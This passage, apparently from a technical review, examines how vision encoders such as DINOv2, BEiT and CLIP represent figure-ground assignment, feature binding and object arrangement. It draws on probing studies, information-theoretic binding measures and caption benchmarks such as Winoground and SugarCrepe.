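An encoder that follows a contour from patch to patch can represent where the edge between two regions runs, but not necessarily which region the edge belongs to. According to *Task set and instructions influence the weight of figural priors*, in figure-ground assignment a viewer assigns a shared border to only one side and sees that side as shaped and nearer.

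Grouping patches into objects doesn't establish which region is the figure and which is the background. Suppose an encoder sorted every patch correctly into front car, rear car and house. The groups would be the same whether the front car hid part of the rear car or filled a gap in it. *Figure–ground organization and the emergence of proto-objects in the visual cortex* (von der Heydt, 2015) describes an experiment that shows why the difference matters. Viewers saw a face cut into horizontal strips on a display with stereoscopic depth. They recognised it easily when the strips appeared to lie behind the bars that separated them, and with difficulty when the strips appeared in front. When the strips appeared in front, the cut edges seemed to belong to them, so each strip looked like a separate object.

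Some neurons in the monkey visual cortex, especially in area V2, respond differently depending on which side of a border the figure is on. One neuron that von der Heydt describes fired strongly when the edge in its small field of view belonged to a square on the left, and hardly at all when an identical edge belonged to a square on the right. The information about the square came from contours far outside that field of view.

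According to *Directional organization and shape formation*, the figure-ground cues that Danish psychologist Edgar Rubin identified in the early twentieth century include surroundedness, convexity, symmetry and parallelism. The cues differ in strength. In *Gestalt laws enhance the representation of figures over backgrounds*, by van Ham, Jeurissen and colleagues (2026), ten people looked at strips of textured regions of matched size and judged whether one region was figure or background. They saw 92 percent of enclosed regions, 87 percent of convex regions and 66.5 percent of symmetrical regions as figures, though the result for symmetry did not differ significantly from chance. Enclosure also seems to matter most when the cues conflict. In *Perceptual representation and effectiveness of local figure–ground cues in natural contours*, closure significantly predicted which side of a natural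 contour people chose, but convexity and symmetry did not.

### Photographs with their textures replaced

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* tests whether encoders use the same cues. The researchers fitted a linear probe to each layer of 25 encoders, using photographs with one dominant object, and kept each encoder's best layer. On new photographs, the probes correctly classified between 95.8 and 98.2 percent of patches as figure or background. A guess based on location scored 79.8 percent, and probes on random networks also scored far lower than those on the encoders.

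The researchers also tried simple rules that start from the true outlines and pick one region as the figure. Picking by area was right for 92.4 percent of patches. Comparing this rule with the encoders isn't fair, because no encoder receives the outlines, but the result shows that picking the figure in these photographs is easy once the two regions are separated.

The researchers tested whether the probes relied on texture by keeping each photograph's outlines and filling the figure and the background with random textures or plain colours. In other versions, they swapped the two fillings or split the figure into two differently filled parts. They did not retrain the probes, so if an encoder had recognised figures by materials such as fur or car paint, its probe should have failed on these images.

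Most probes lost little accuracy. The large CLIP encoder fell from 97.0 to 96.6 percent, and the large version of BEiT-3, an encoder trained on masked images and text, rose from 98.1 to 98.6. The smaller version of FlexiViT, which was trained on ImageNet labels, dropped the most, from 95.8 to 85.8 percent. These results are good evidence that most of the encoders don't need familiar textures to separate figure from ground, but weaker evidence that they use shape, because the area rule scored 94.4 percent on the same images, higher than nine of the encoders did. An encoder could do well by separating two uniform fillings and then picking a region of typical size.

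### Testing one shape cue at a time

The researchers therefore designed images in which size and position gave little help, again with random fillings, and applied the probes without retraining:

- **Surroundedness:** A random shape with both convex and concave parts lies entirely within the background. It either covers 8 to 25 percent of the image, away from the centre, or 50 to 60 percent.
- **Convexity:** A single parabola divides the image, so that one region bulges into the other.
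- **Parallelism:** Curved stripes of constant width cross the image.
- **Symmetry:** Wavy borders divide the image into four columns, and mirror-symmetric borders mark the figure.

The table gives the percentage of patches that the probes classified correctly for some of the encoders, with two of the baselines:

| Encoder or baseline | Surroundedness | Convexity | Parallelism | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
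| BEiT-3, large | 98.6 | 73.0 | 63.5 | 50.1 |
| DINOv3, large | 96.8 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 53.2 |
| DINOv2, large | 96.1 | 67.7 | 65.2 | 55.2 |
| CLIP, large | 96.1 | 68.5 | 59.2 | 52.8 |
| MAE, large | 93.1 | 62.2 | 52.5 | 50.2 |
| SigLIP 2, large | 91.9 | 62.7 | 53.5 | 52.1 |
| FlexiViT, base | 78.7 | 55.5 | 49.8 | 50.4 |
| Location guess | 72.1 | 53.1 | 49.6 | 50.1 |
| Area rule | 66.0 | 54.8 | 62.7 | 52.3 |

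Every encoder beat all the baselines on surroundedness. On convexity, 23 of the 25 scored between 60 and 73 percent, compared with 55.0 percent for the best simple rule, which shows a consistent but modest preference for the convex side. The parallelism results are harder to interpret, because only the large DINOv2 and BEiT-3 encoders beat the area rule. Symmetry had almost no effect, and no encoder scored above 56.7 percent.

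The probes' training may explain part of the strong result for surroundedness. In a photograph with one dominant object, the background usually surrounds that object, so a probe can learn this cue from its labels. The test shows that the encoders represent surroundedness in a form that carries over to unfamiliar shapes, but it can't show that an encoder would treat the surrounded region as figure without the probe.

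Encoders that score low on the other cues can still contain the relevant information. When the researchers trained new probes directly on the convexity images, the large BEiT-3 rose from 73.0 to 97.7 percent. The same change raised the large DINOv2 from 65.2 to 89.5 percent on parallelism and from 55.2 to 81.8 percent on symmetry. The embeddings therefore contain information about which region is symmetrical, but the weights that separate figure from ground in photographs hardly use it.

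People's preference for seeing convex regions as the figure can also be weak. Peterson and Campbell (2023), in *Backward masking implicates cortico-cortical recurrent processes in convex figure context effects*, describe an earlier experiment in which people saw black-and-white displays for a tenth of a second. When the display had two regions, as the encoders' test images do, people chose the convex side only slightly more often than chance. With eight alternating regions, they chose convex regions 85 to 90 percent of the time, provided that the concave regions were all the same colour. The sizes of the human and encoder effects aren't directly comparable, because the percentages for people count judgements about a region and those for encoders count patches. Testing encoders on images with eight regions would show whether the additional regions strengthen their preference too.

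### Layers, model size and training

Figure-ground information rises over the first few layers and peaks around the middle of most encoders, and in some it declines towards the end. Probes on the early layers scored above chance on photographs but around chance on the retextured and synthetic images, so they probably relied on features that merely tend to accompany figures.

The choice of layer also affects the scores for convexity and parallelism. The researchers picked each encoder's best layer using photographs, but in some encoders the preference for the convex or parallel-sided region was stronger in later layers. For parallelism, this is evidence that those encoders respond to more than area, although the scores in the table don't show it.

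Large encoders generally did better than the base-size versions of the same models. Across 12 matched pairs, the difference was statistically significant for photographs, retextured images, surroundedness and parallelism, but not for convexity or symmetry. One exception was MAE, whose base-size version scored 95.9 percent on retextured images, compared with 94.7 percent for the large version.

Encoders trained only to recognise ImageNet classes were the weakest family. They did significantly worse than both the masked-image and the image-text encoders on the replaced-texture and convexity tests. Self-distillation encoders did not differ significantly from any other family on any test. Among the recognition encoders, DeiT III lost much less accuracy than the others when textures were replaced.

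These comparisons are weak evidence about the training objectives themselves, because the families also differ in data and some encoders were trained in more than one way. BEiT-3, the strongest encoder in the group the study labels masked image modelling, also learned from text and then from ImageNet labels. The study used the spatial versions of Perception Encoder, which learned to imitate SAM 2, so their good results may come partly from the annotated object masks used to train SAM 2.

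### Why BEiT fills in a notch

The probes show that many encoders represent convexity, but not how a network comes to prefer the convex side. Arnold and Gröbner looked for the mechanism in BEiT. They drew 10,000 darts, four-sided shapes like an arrowhead with a notch in the back, varying their position, size, orientation and angles. If $S$ is the dart and $\mathcal{H}(S)$ is its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it, then the notch is the difference between them:

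$$M = \mathcal{H}(S) \setminus S$$

Arnold and Gröbner hid the patches that cover $M$ and let BEiT fill them in. White patches would preserve the notch, and black patches would turn the dart into a solid triangle. BEiT reliably favoured the triangle.

BEiT suits this analysis because it doesn't predict pixels. For each hidden patch, it gives a score to every entry in a fixed codebook of visual patterns. Each attention head adds its output to the patch's embedding, and the scores come from multiplying the final embedding by a matrix $W_{\mathcal{V}}$. It is therefore possible to multiply one head's output by the same matrix and see which entries that head favours. For head $h$ in layer $l$, with output $o_{l,h}$, the attribution is

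$$\text{Attribution}(l,h) = \left(o_{l,h}^\top W_{\mathcal{V}}\right)[T_{\text{figure}}] - \left(o_{l,h}^\top W_{\mathcal{V}}\right)[T_{\text{ground}}]$$

Here $T_{\text{figure}}$ is the set of codebook entries for the black completion and $T_{\text{ground}}$ is the set for the white one. If a head adds 0.5 to the score for black and 0.2 to the score for white, its attribution is 0.3, and it pushes BEiT towards the triangle. A negative value means the head pushes BEiT towards the notch.

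The same measure, applied to the accumulated embedding instead of a single head, stayed near zero through most of the network. It shifted towards the triangle only in the last layer, where it also varied much more from dart to dart. Some individual heads showed a preference earlier. Head 9 in the first layer consistently but slightly favoured the convex completion, and head 6 in the tenth layer favoured the notch.

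Attribution measures only what a head adds directly to the final scores. A first-layer head such as head 9 can have a much larger effect through later layers, so Arnold and Gröbner also multiplied its output by a factor $\alpha$, where $\alpha = 1$ leaves BEiT unchanged and $\alpha = 0$ removes the head. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the predicted probabilities, which had been closer to the triangle, became closer to the dart, and in their example BEiT preserved the notch.

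Arnold and Gröbner conclude that this head introduces an early bias towards convexity, which later layers amplify. The intervention is good evidence that the head affects the completion, but its role may be simpler than they propose. In these images, the convex completion is always black and the notch is always white. A head that spread the colour of nearby black patches into the gap, or that just favoured black, would also have a positive attribution, and weakening it would also bring back the notch. Repeating the test with white darts on black, and with hidden patches beside a straight edge, would help separate these explanations. Arnold and Gröbner also tried several heads with factors from −2 to 2, which makes it easier to find one striking case.

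There is independent evidence for the preference for convexity. In the study of 25 encoders, probes on BEiT selected the convex side for 63.2 percent of patches in the base version and 65.9 percent in the large one, although both versions had further training on labelled images. In MAE, Li, Wen and colleagues found that activity on convex regions resembled activity on figures in photographs. Adding a margin around one of their three test images reversed the assignment, so convexity alone did not determine it. The specific head is less likely to generalise, because Li, Lin and colleagues found that different completion tasks depended on different heads in MAE's decoder.

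### Image-text encoders and crowded scenes

The probe results apply fairly well to image-text encoders, because the study included them. CLIP used surroundedness and convexity about as much as the DINO models did, while SigLIP 2, the starting point for Qwen3-VL's encoder, was somewhat weaker on both. The account of BEiT's mechanism doesn't apply as directly. CLIP has no codebook and never fills in hidden patches, so computing this attribution for it requires choosing a different pair of outputs to compare. The weights of a figure-ground probe might serve that purpose.

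Crowded scenes are a bigger problem because the same patch can be both figure and ground. In a row of parked cars, the middle car is figure against the house but ground against the car in front of it, so one label per patch is not enough. A probe could do very well on the photographs in this study by marking the most prominent object, even if it had no information about which of two overlapping cars is in front.

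Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing this in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*. They averaged an encoder's embeddings over each annotated region and trained linear classifiers on the difference between two regions' averages. With OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the classifier identified which of two regions in an indoor scene was farther away with an AUC of 99.2 percent, where 50 is guessing. The AUC was lower, at 81.2 percent, for deciding whether two separated pieces belonged to one partly hidden object. DINOv2 scored 99.7 percent on the depth task and 84.4 percent on the hidden-object task.

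Relative depth helps to assign borders, since the border between two overlapping objects belongs to the nearer one. But Zhan and colleagues included only pairs in which one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other, which would exclude many overlapping objects. The regions also didn't have to touch, and the annotations had already separated them. The result makes it plausible that image-text encoders contain enough information to order objects in a cluttered room by depth, but it doesn't show that they assign the borders.

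A direct test would keep an edge the same and move the object from one side of it to the other, as experiments on V2 neurons do. *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos* applied this approach to PredNet, a network trained to predict video, and found units whose response to the same edge depended on which side the object was on. In a vision transformer, the natural place to look is the patches that contain the border, but the study of 25 encoders excluded those patches because they have no single correct label.

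## Which features belong to which object

Even if an encoder assigned every patch and border to the right object, a model could still attach a feature to the wrong one. For example, an image of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colors and shapes as an image of a blue square and a red circle. Telling the two images apart requires feature binding, which here means matching each color to its shape.

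Huang and colleagues measured feature binding in bits. They recovered nearly all of the binding information from DINOv2's patch embeddings, but only about half from its [CLS] token. The gap is relevant to CLIP, which compares a single vector for the image with a single vector for the caption and often fails to detect when the colours of two objects in a caption have been swapped.

### Measuring binding in bits

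Huang and colleagues describe each scene with two lists of ones and zeros. The feature code $F$ has an entry for every feature, and the object code $O$ has an entry for every combination of features that could form an object:

| Image | $F$ (red, blue, square, circle) | $O$ (red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle) |
|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Blue square, red circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

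The entries record only presence, so two identical red squares count once unless location is one of the features.

The binding information in a representation $Z$ is the amount by which $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the object code:

$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

If the two images are equally likely, the uncertainty before looking at $Z$ is

$$H(O) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{2} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

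If a representation $Z$ always identifies the image it came from, no uncertainty remains, so $Z$ contains 1 bit of binding information. If $Z$ stores only the feature list, the full bit of uncertainty remains and $Z$ contains no binding information. If $Z$ identifies the right image 90 percent of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and $Z$ contains 0.53 bits of binding information.

Features alone can also narrow down which objects are present. Suppose we add two more images, with the same arrangements in green and yellow, and make all four equally likely. Now $H(O)$ is 2 bits. A plain feature list reveals which pair of colours is present, which rules out two images and gives 1 bit of $I(O;Z)$ without any binding. The conditional version subtracts this contribution:

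$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$$

For the feature list, this difference is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and for a complete representation it is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. In the original pair, the feature code never varies, so $I(F;Z)$ is zero and both measures give 1 bit.

The estimate of $H(O \mid Z)$ comes from a probe's loss, so a weak probe makes the estimate of $I(O;Z)$ too low. The conditional measure can be wrong in either direction, because it also depends on a probe for features, and a weak feature probe would make it too high.

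Huang and colleagues also prove that no layer can add binding information that the previous layer lacked, although a layer can make this information easier for a simple probe to extract.

### The [CLS] token and the patch embeddings

The main experiment used 8 colours and 8 shapes, which make 64 possible objects. For each image, the researchers picked 6 colours and 6 shapes, chose 18 of the 36 possible combinations so that every colour and shape appeared, and placed them at random without overlap. There are 8,058,525,440 ways to choose the 18 objects once the colours and shapes are fixed. The test images used 131 selections of colours and shapes, none of which appeared in training, so a probe had to recover

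$$H(O) = \log_2(131 \times 8{,}058{,}525{,}440) \approx 39.9 \text{ bits}$$

The feature code accounts for 7.0 of these bits and the choice of combinations for the other 32.9.

Researchers trained linear probes, quadratic probes and small neural networks on the [CLS] token of DINOv2-Large. They used an attention probe for the patch embeddings. This probe learns a query for each possible object, averages the patches weighted by how well they match the query, and applies a quadratic probe to the result.

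| Representation and probe | Bits recovered | Share of 39.9 bits (%) | Share of the bits beyond features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS], linear | 5.7 | 14.3 | 0.8 |
| [CLS], quadratic | 17.9 | 44.9 | 37.9 |
| [CLS], neural network | 19.4 | 48.5 | 42.4 |
| All patches, attention probe | 36.8 | 92.2 | 94.1 |

The linear probe recovered 5.7 bits of information, but all except 0.3 bits follows from knowing which colours and shapes are present. The neural network did little better than the quadratic probe, which suggests that most of the binding information in the [CLS] token takes a quadratic form.

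An example shows why multiplication helps. Give red and square the value 1, and blue and circle the value −1. Adding all four values gives 0 for both of our images. If we first multiply each object's colour by its shape and then add, the image with the red square gives 1 + 1 = 2 and the image with the blue square gives −1 − 1 = −2. Huang and colleagues found signs of such a rule in the [CLS] token. They made all probes for red objects share one set of colour weights, and all probes for squares one set of shape weights. The probes lost only 2.4 bits as a result. Much of the binding therefore follows a pattern that applies across combinations.

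The comparison between [CLS] and patches is uneven because [CLS] is one vector, while the patches are hundreds of vectors of the same length. The attention probe also contributes to the result by selecting among the patches, and its highest weight almost always fell on a patch of the relevant object. Because the shapes don't overlap, a patch on the red square can contain "red" from its own pixels and "square" from its neighbours, and its location keeps the two together. The 92.2 percent result shows that the encoder preserves this information in an accessible form, which doesn't require a separate mechanism for binding. Running the same probe on an untrained encoder would help show how much the training contributes.

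Most vision-language models pass patch embeddings to the language model, so the patch result is more relevant to them than the [CLS] result. However, the patch result comes from DINOv2, and the language model has to select the right patches itself.

### Occlusion and image resolution

To compare datasets, Huang and colleagues used a summary made up of the [CLS] token and the average of all patch embeddings. One dataset was based on CLEVR, which contains computer-generated scenes of simple solid objects. Lowering the camera made the objects overlap more. With the camera at its highest, DINOv2-Large's summary contained 58.7 percent of the binding information beyond features. This share fell with each lower camera position, to 55.4, 53.3, 51.1 and finally 45.0 percent.

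Singal found that partly hiding an object made almost no difference to patch grouping once he matched objects by size. Both findings can be true, because Singal tested whether two visible patches had the same-object signal, which doesn't require knowing what the object is. In one of the most crowded CLEVR images, for example, a red cube covers nearly all of a grey one. An encoder could correctly group the grey cube's few visible patches and still be unable to tell that it is a cube. "Cube" is in the feature code because of the red cube, so failing to recognise the grey object's shape counts as missing binding information, even after conditioning on features.

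Averaging the patches into a summary adds another difficulty, because a mostly hidden object has few patches and so contributes little. Lowering the camera also changes the viewing angle of every object, so occlusion may not explain the whole decline.

Higher resolution helped CLIP, though not equally on all images. Going from 224 to 336 pixels per side increases the number of patches from 256 to 576. The table gives the share of binding information beyond features, again measured from the summary. The last two columns use photographs from Visual Genome, a collection with labelled objects and attributes:

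| Encoder | Coloured shapes | CLEVR | Colours in photographs | Common attributes in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | 47.7 | 68.1 | 45.8 | 39.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 56.4 | 68.5 | 46.4 | 45.6 |
| DINOv2-Large | 41.8 | 61.0 | 41.8 | 47.0 |

The gain was large for coloured shapes and common attributes but under one point in the other two columns. The results for photographs are less certain because the researchers had to assume that objects occur independently. Still, CLIP's summary contains about as much binding information as DINOv2's, which is surprising given how badly CLIP does on tests with captions.

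### What caption tests measure

CLIP is a dual encoder, meaning it encodes images and captions separately and scores each image-caption pair by the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Caption tests check whether a model gives the correct pairing a higher score than an incorrect one.

*Winoground* (2022) is one of the best-known tests. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. The text score requires the model to choose the right caption for both images, the image score requires it to choose the right image for both captions, and the group score requires both of these. A model that scores the four image-caption pairs at random passes the group test one time in six, because 4 of the 24 possible orderings put both correct pairs on top.

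People score an estimated 85.5 percent on the group test. In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) report 10.25 percent for SigLIP-B/16, which is worse than guessing, and 69.75 percent for GPT-4.1, a generative model from April 2025. They used GPT-4.1 because GPT-5 did not provide the probabilities needed for scoring. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) reports a best score of 66.0 percent among open-source models, using a method that also analyses the grammar of the captions.

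Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score underestimates models. Suppose the first image scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.28 with the other, and the second image scores 0.34 with its own and 0.33 with the other. Each image matches its own caption best, but the first caption scores higher with the second image, so the item fails. Their alternative compares the totals of the two possible one-to-one matchings. Here the correct pairings total 0.64 and the wrong ones 0.61, so the item passes. For a dual encoder with image vectors $i_1, i_2$ and caption vectors $c_1, c_2$, scaled to length 1, this condition is the same as

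$$(i_1 - i_2) \cdot (c_1 - c_2) > 0$$

The condition checks only whether the difference between the images points the same way as the difference between the captions. SigLIP's score rises to 67 percent and GPT-4.1's to 91.38 percent. But guessing now succeeds half the time, so SigLIP's result is modest. GPT-4.1's score is also not directly comparable with the human score of 85.5 percent, which uses a different scoring rule.

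Winoground also tests more than binding. The two images in an item are separate photographs, so they can differ in setting, style and layout. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that models may also fail because the relevant object is small or out of focus.

ARO has over 50,000 items built from existing photograph collections. Each item pairs an image with a correct caption and versions of that caption with the attributes, relations or word order changed. Many of the altered captions are implausible, such as "the grass is eating the horse", so a model that can tell plausible sentences from implausible ones can reject them without using the image.

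SugarCrepe reduces this problem by using a language model to write fluent wrong captions, but only some of its items require binding. If the wrong caption adds or replaces an object, a list of the image's features is enough to reject it. Items that swap two objects or attributes are harder to solve this way. CLIP scores 80 percent on replacements but only 62 percent on swaps, where guessing would score 50 percent. Many improved versions of CLIP were trained on COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's images, so their scores may partly reflect familiarity with the data. A later version, SugarCrepe++, includes a correct caption in different words, which makes it harder to succeed using wording alone.

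*Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) examines what lies behind higher SugarCrepe scores by testing how well models recognise a single item, as in "There is a dark brown sofa", and how much of that accuracy they lose when the same item appears in a full caption. CE-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on difficult wrong captions, scored 87.0 percent on SugarCrepe, compared with 81.0 percent for CLIP. It also recognised single items better, but it lost a larger share of that accuracy in full captions (3.72 percent, compared with 2.28 percent for CLIP). The study doesn't test binding, because its wrong captions use only features and objects that are absent from the annotated scene, so a model could reject them using just a list of the scene's features and objects.

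ARO and SugarCrepe keep the image the same and change only the caption. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) instead edited one detail of a generated scene, such as the colour of a tin, and wrote matching captions. On average, 8 percent of the pixels differ between the two images in a pair, compared with 97 percent in earlier tests that used paired images. All 22 dual encoders they tested scored at or below chance on the 1,776 pairs.

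This is strong evidence that these encoders miss small changes in crowded scenes, but the evidence isn't specific to binding. Only about a fifth of the pairs swap something between two objects. In most of the others, a model could in principle succeed by detecting a change such as blue replacing red. The scoring rule also makes results below chance likely. Two nearly identical images have nearly identical vectors, so both tend to match the same caption best, even if the small difference between the vectors points in the right direction. Zhu and colleagues' matching score would help distinguish these possibilities.

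### Whether CLIP's image vector lacks the binding

CLIP could fail these tests because its image vector doesn't record which colour belongs to which object, or because the comparison with the caption doesn't use that information. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested the two explanations separately in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. A bag-of-words model treats an image or caption as an unordered collection of concepts.

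When CLIP had to choose between a correct caption for an image of two objects and one with the attributes swapped, it chose correctly 58 percent of the time on CLEVR and 50 percent on generated scenes with pairs of animals. Linear probes were then trained on the image vector alone, with one probe to identify the colour of the cube, another for the sphere, and so on. On combinations not seen in training, the probes scored 96 percent on CLEVR and 95 percent on the animals.

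Beating the stated baseline of 12 percent, for guessing one of eight colours, is not enough to show binding. A list of features would narrow the choice to the two colours in the image, so guessing between them would be right half the time. For a better comparison, Koishigarina and colleagues trained an encoder to record the attributes without their objects, and its image vectors gave 66 percent. CLIP's 96 percent is far above that, so its image vector contains binding information for two simple objects.

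Information about which features belong to which object becomes less accessible as scenes contain more objects. On CLEVR, accuracy fell from about 90 percent with two objects to about 60 percent with many. In another test, a linear probe had to detect a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Its accuracy stayed above 80 percent with up to 35 objects, while accuracy at matching the image with captions stayed at chance.

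These results seem to conflict with the finding that a linear probe recovered almost no binding from DINOv2's [CLS] token. The two tests used different encoders, and that probe had to identify 18 objects instead of two. Huang and colleagues argue that linear probes are too weak for measuring binding, but this is mainly a reason to doubt negative results. A probe's weakness can't explain why CLIP's vectors did so much better than those of an encoder trained only to list features.

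Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, explain how the information could be present without helping CLIP match captions. They found that CLIP's vector for a two-object scene is close to the sum of one vector for each object:

$$f(\text{red square, blue circle}) \approx u_{\text{red square}} + u_{\text{blue circle}}$$

On the animal scenes, sums of object vectors accounted for 75 to 84 percent of the variation in image vectors. The researchers could also edit a scene by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. After they removed the parts of the image vector explained by separate colours and shapes, a probe still identified the objects with 85 percent accuracy, down from 96. Removing the object vectors reduced accuracy to 1 percent. Some of this structure doesn't depend on training, since a probe on a randomly initialised image encoder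 identified objects with 71 percent accuracy.

CLIP's vector for "red square" doesn't follow predictably from how it represents "red" and "square" elsewhere. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from the objects' colours and shapes, then tested them on combinations left out of training. The predicted image vectors generally contained the right colours and shapes, but the right objects could be identified from them at most 20 percent of the time. If the image and text encoders each represent combinations in their own irregular way, no shared rule would make their vectors match for a new combination.

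Two other papers attribute the problem to the vectors themselves. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) argues that the encoders completely lose the information needed to learn binding, which is hard to reconcile with the probe results, at least for simple scenes. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) offers a proof that a vector space like CLIP's cannot distinguish different attribute bindings. The proof assumes that an attribute changes an object's vector only slightly, and it considers attributes that are equally similar to both objects. The changes then add up to the same total whichever object has which attribute.

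Uselis and colleagues provide evidence that an encoder can represent a scene as a single vector and still keep track of which features belong to which object. They trained small dual encoders from scratch on artificial scenes with up to two objects. With 400 possible objects, the encoders learned to recognise unseen combinations once training covered about half of all combinations. With 2,500 or more, about 30 percent was enough. The encoders that recognised unseen combinations multiplied features together, as in the red and blue example above. Most of these experiments used symbolic descriptions of scenes instead of pictures, so they show that this kind of binding is possible, but not that CLIP would learn it from ordinary photographs.

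### Training data and proposed fixes

*Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP* (Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox, 2025) traces the problem to captions. If only one image in a training batch shows a bus and a submarine, CLIP can match it to its caption by those two objects, without using their colours. Captions also often mention only the most noticeable object and few of its attributes.

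One study trained small CLIP models on images of one or two handwritten-style digits that differed in colour, size and other attributes. In one version of the training data, the mix of images and captions matched 100 examples from a web dataset. Models trained on this version chose the correct pairing of colour and digit 50.5 percent of the time. When every image had two digits and the captions described both suitably, the same small model reached 94.7 percent. Using a larger model and batch size raised accuracy to only 54.7 percent with the web-like data, but to 100 percent with the two-digit data.

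This is good evidence that the training data can prevent binding in a model that is otherwise able to learn it. It fits the finding that encoders need to see enough combinations. But the images contain at most two digits in a simple grid, and other obstacles may matter more in crowded photographs.

A common remedy is to add hard negatives, which are wrong captions that differ only slightly from the right one. NegCLIP does this by shuffling nouns and adjectives. Koishigarina and colleagues tried a smaller change that leaves both encoders frozen and multiplies the caption vector by a learned matrix $A$:

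$$\text{score} = f_{\text{image}}^\top A\, f_{\text{text}}$$

They trained the matrix with hard negatives too. It raised accuracy on swapped captions from 58 to 95 percent on CLEVR, which supports the view that both vectors already contained the binding. The gains on photographs were smaller:

| Model (training images) | ARO attributes (%) | ARO relations (%) | SugarCrepe replace (%) | SugarCrepe swap (%) |
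|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63 | 63 | 80 | 62 |
| NegCLIP (COCO) | 71 | 81 | 85 | 75 |
| CLIP with matrix (COCO) | 69 | 82 | 82 | 74 |
| CLIP with matrix (CC3M) | 68 | 78 | 80 | 68 |

The last row is the fairer test for SugarCrepe, because CC3M is a separate collection of web images. In that row, the matrix improved the swap score by only 6 points, so poor alignment may explain less of the failure on photographs than on CLEVR. The matrix also slightly reduced accuracy at classifying single objects.

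*Object-centric Binding in Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining* (Assouel, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single image vector with one vector for each phrase in the caption. Its model, OC-CLIP, drops the [CLS] token and uses a language model to split each caption into phrases, such as "red square" and "blue circle". Each phrase becomes a query, and the queries compete for the image's patches. The patches assigned to a query form a vector called a slot, which the model compares with that query's phrase, so the features of different objects can stay separate.

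OC-CLIP scored 88.9 percent on SugarCrepe's swapped attributes, compared with 72.4 percent for an ordinary CLIP-style model fine-tuned on the same data. On ARO's attribute test, the scores were 84.0 and 60.0 percent. OC-CLIP used DINOv2 as its image encoder for these results, but it scored nearly as well with a CLIP-style encoder (87.5 and 83.2 percent), so DINOv2 isn't the main source of the gain. The competition between queries explains only part of the gain, since removing the competition lowered the swapped-attribute score by about 3 points.

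Gurung and colleagues object that the language model does most of the binding when it splits up the caption. They are right about the caption, because OC-CLIP never has to work out which adjective belongs to which noun. But it still has to find the red patches that form a square, so the improvement suggests that comparing phrases with patches preserves binding better than comparing two summary vectors. Assouel and colleagues expect the version of OC-CLIP built on pretrained encoders to work only within the vocabulary of its additional training. *Lost in the Slots* (2026) notes that earlier studies have not established whether existing object-centric methods are enough to fix binding failures in practice.

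## From objects to relations and whole scenes

A full description of the photograph of two red cars would include where things are, with one car to the left of the other and both in front of a house. An encoder could bind every colour to the right object and still lose this information, because the same objects can be arranged in many ways. Arrangement also matters within a single object, since car parts form a car only when they are put together in the right way.

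### The same pieces in two arrangements

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested encoders with pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. An image generator produced each pair by adjusting the pieces to suit both arrangements at once. A network that only collected local textures could not tell the two images apart.

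The configural shape score is the share of the $N$ pairs in which a network $f$ names both animals correctly:

$$\text{CSS}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

A network that answered "wolf" to both images would get one right but score zero. Guessing at random among the nine animals would get both right 1/81 of the time, or about 1.2 percent.

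Among 86 networks, the DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP encoders scored highest, and the best came close to people who saw each image for three quarters of a second. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to the score:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Configural shape score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 75.0 | 77.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 84.1 | 61.1 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 76.4 | 23.6 |
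| BagNet-33 | 61.3 | 5.5 |

BagNet-33 can only use features up to 33 pixels wide, so its low score is evidence that the seams between pieces don't reveal the answer. The gap between SigLIP and the supervised transformer is harder to interpret because the anagrams look like paintings, which are probably more common in SigLIP's web data than in ImageNet. Some of the gap may come from familiarity with the style.

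Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention in selected layers of DINOv2. The score fell sharply when each patch could attend only to patches one or two steps away, especially when the restriction applied to a middle layer, but barely changed when patches could attend only to more distant ones. Each puzzle piece is about four and a half patches wide, so the first restriction left most patches with little information from outside their own piece. The supervised transformer depended less on long-range attention, although its score also had less room to fall.

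In the early layers of a large EVA-CLIP encoder, two images made of the same pieces had similar vectors. By the last layers, two images of the same animal had more similar vectors, and sharing pieces no longer affected similarity.

### Several objects in one vector

Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024) examined how far nine encoders keep the objects in a photograph separate in their representations, in *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*. They chose 16,288 photographs from COCO, each with a main object, such as a cat or dog, and a secondary one, such as a chair, bench, bed or couch. They balanced the combinations so that recognising the cat would not help a probe guess the chair.

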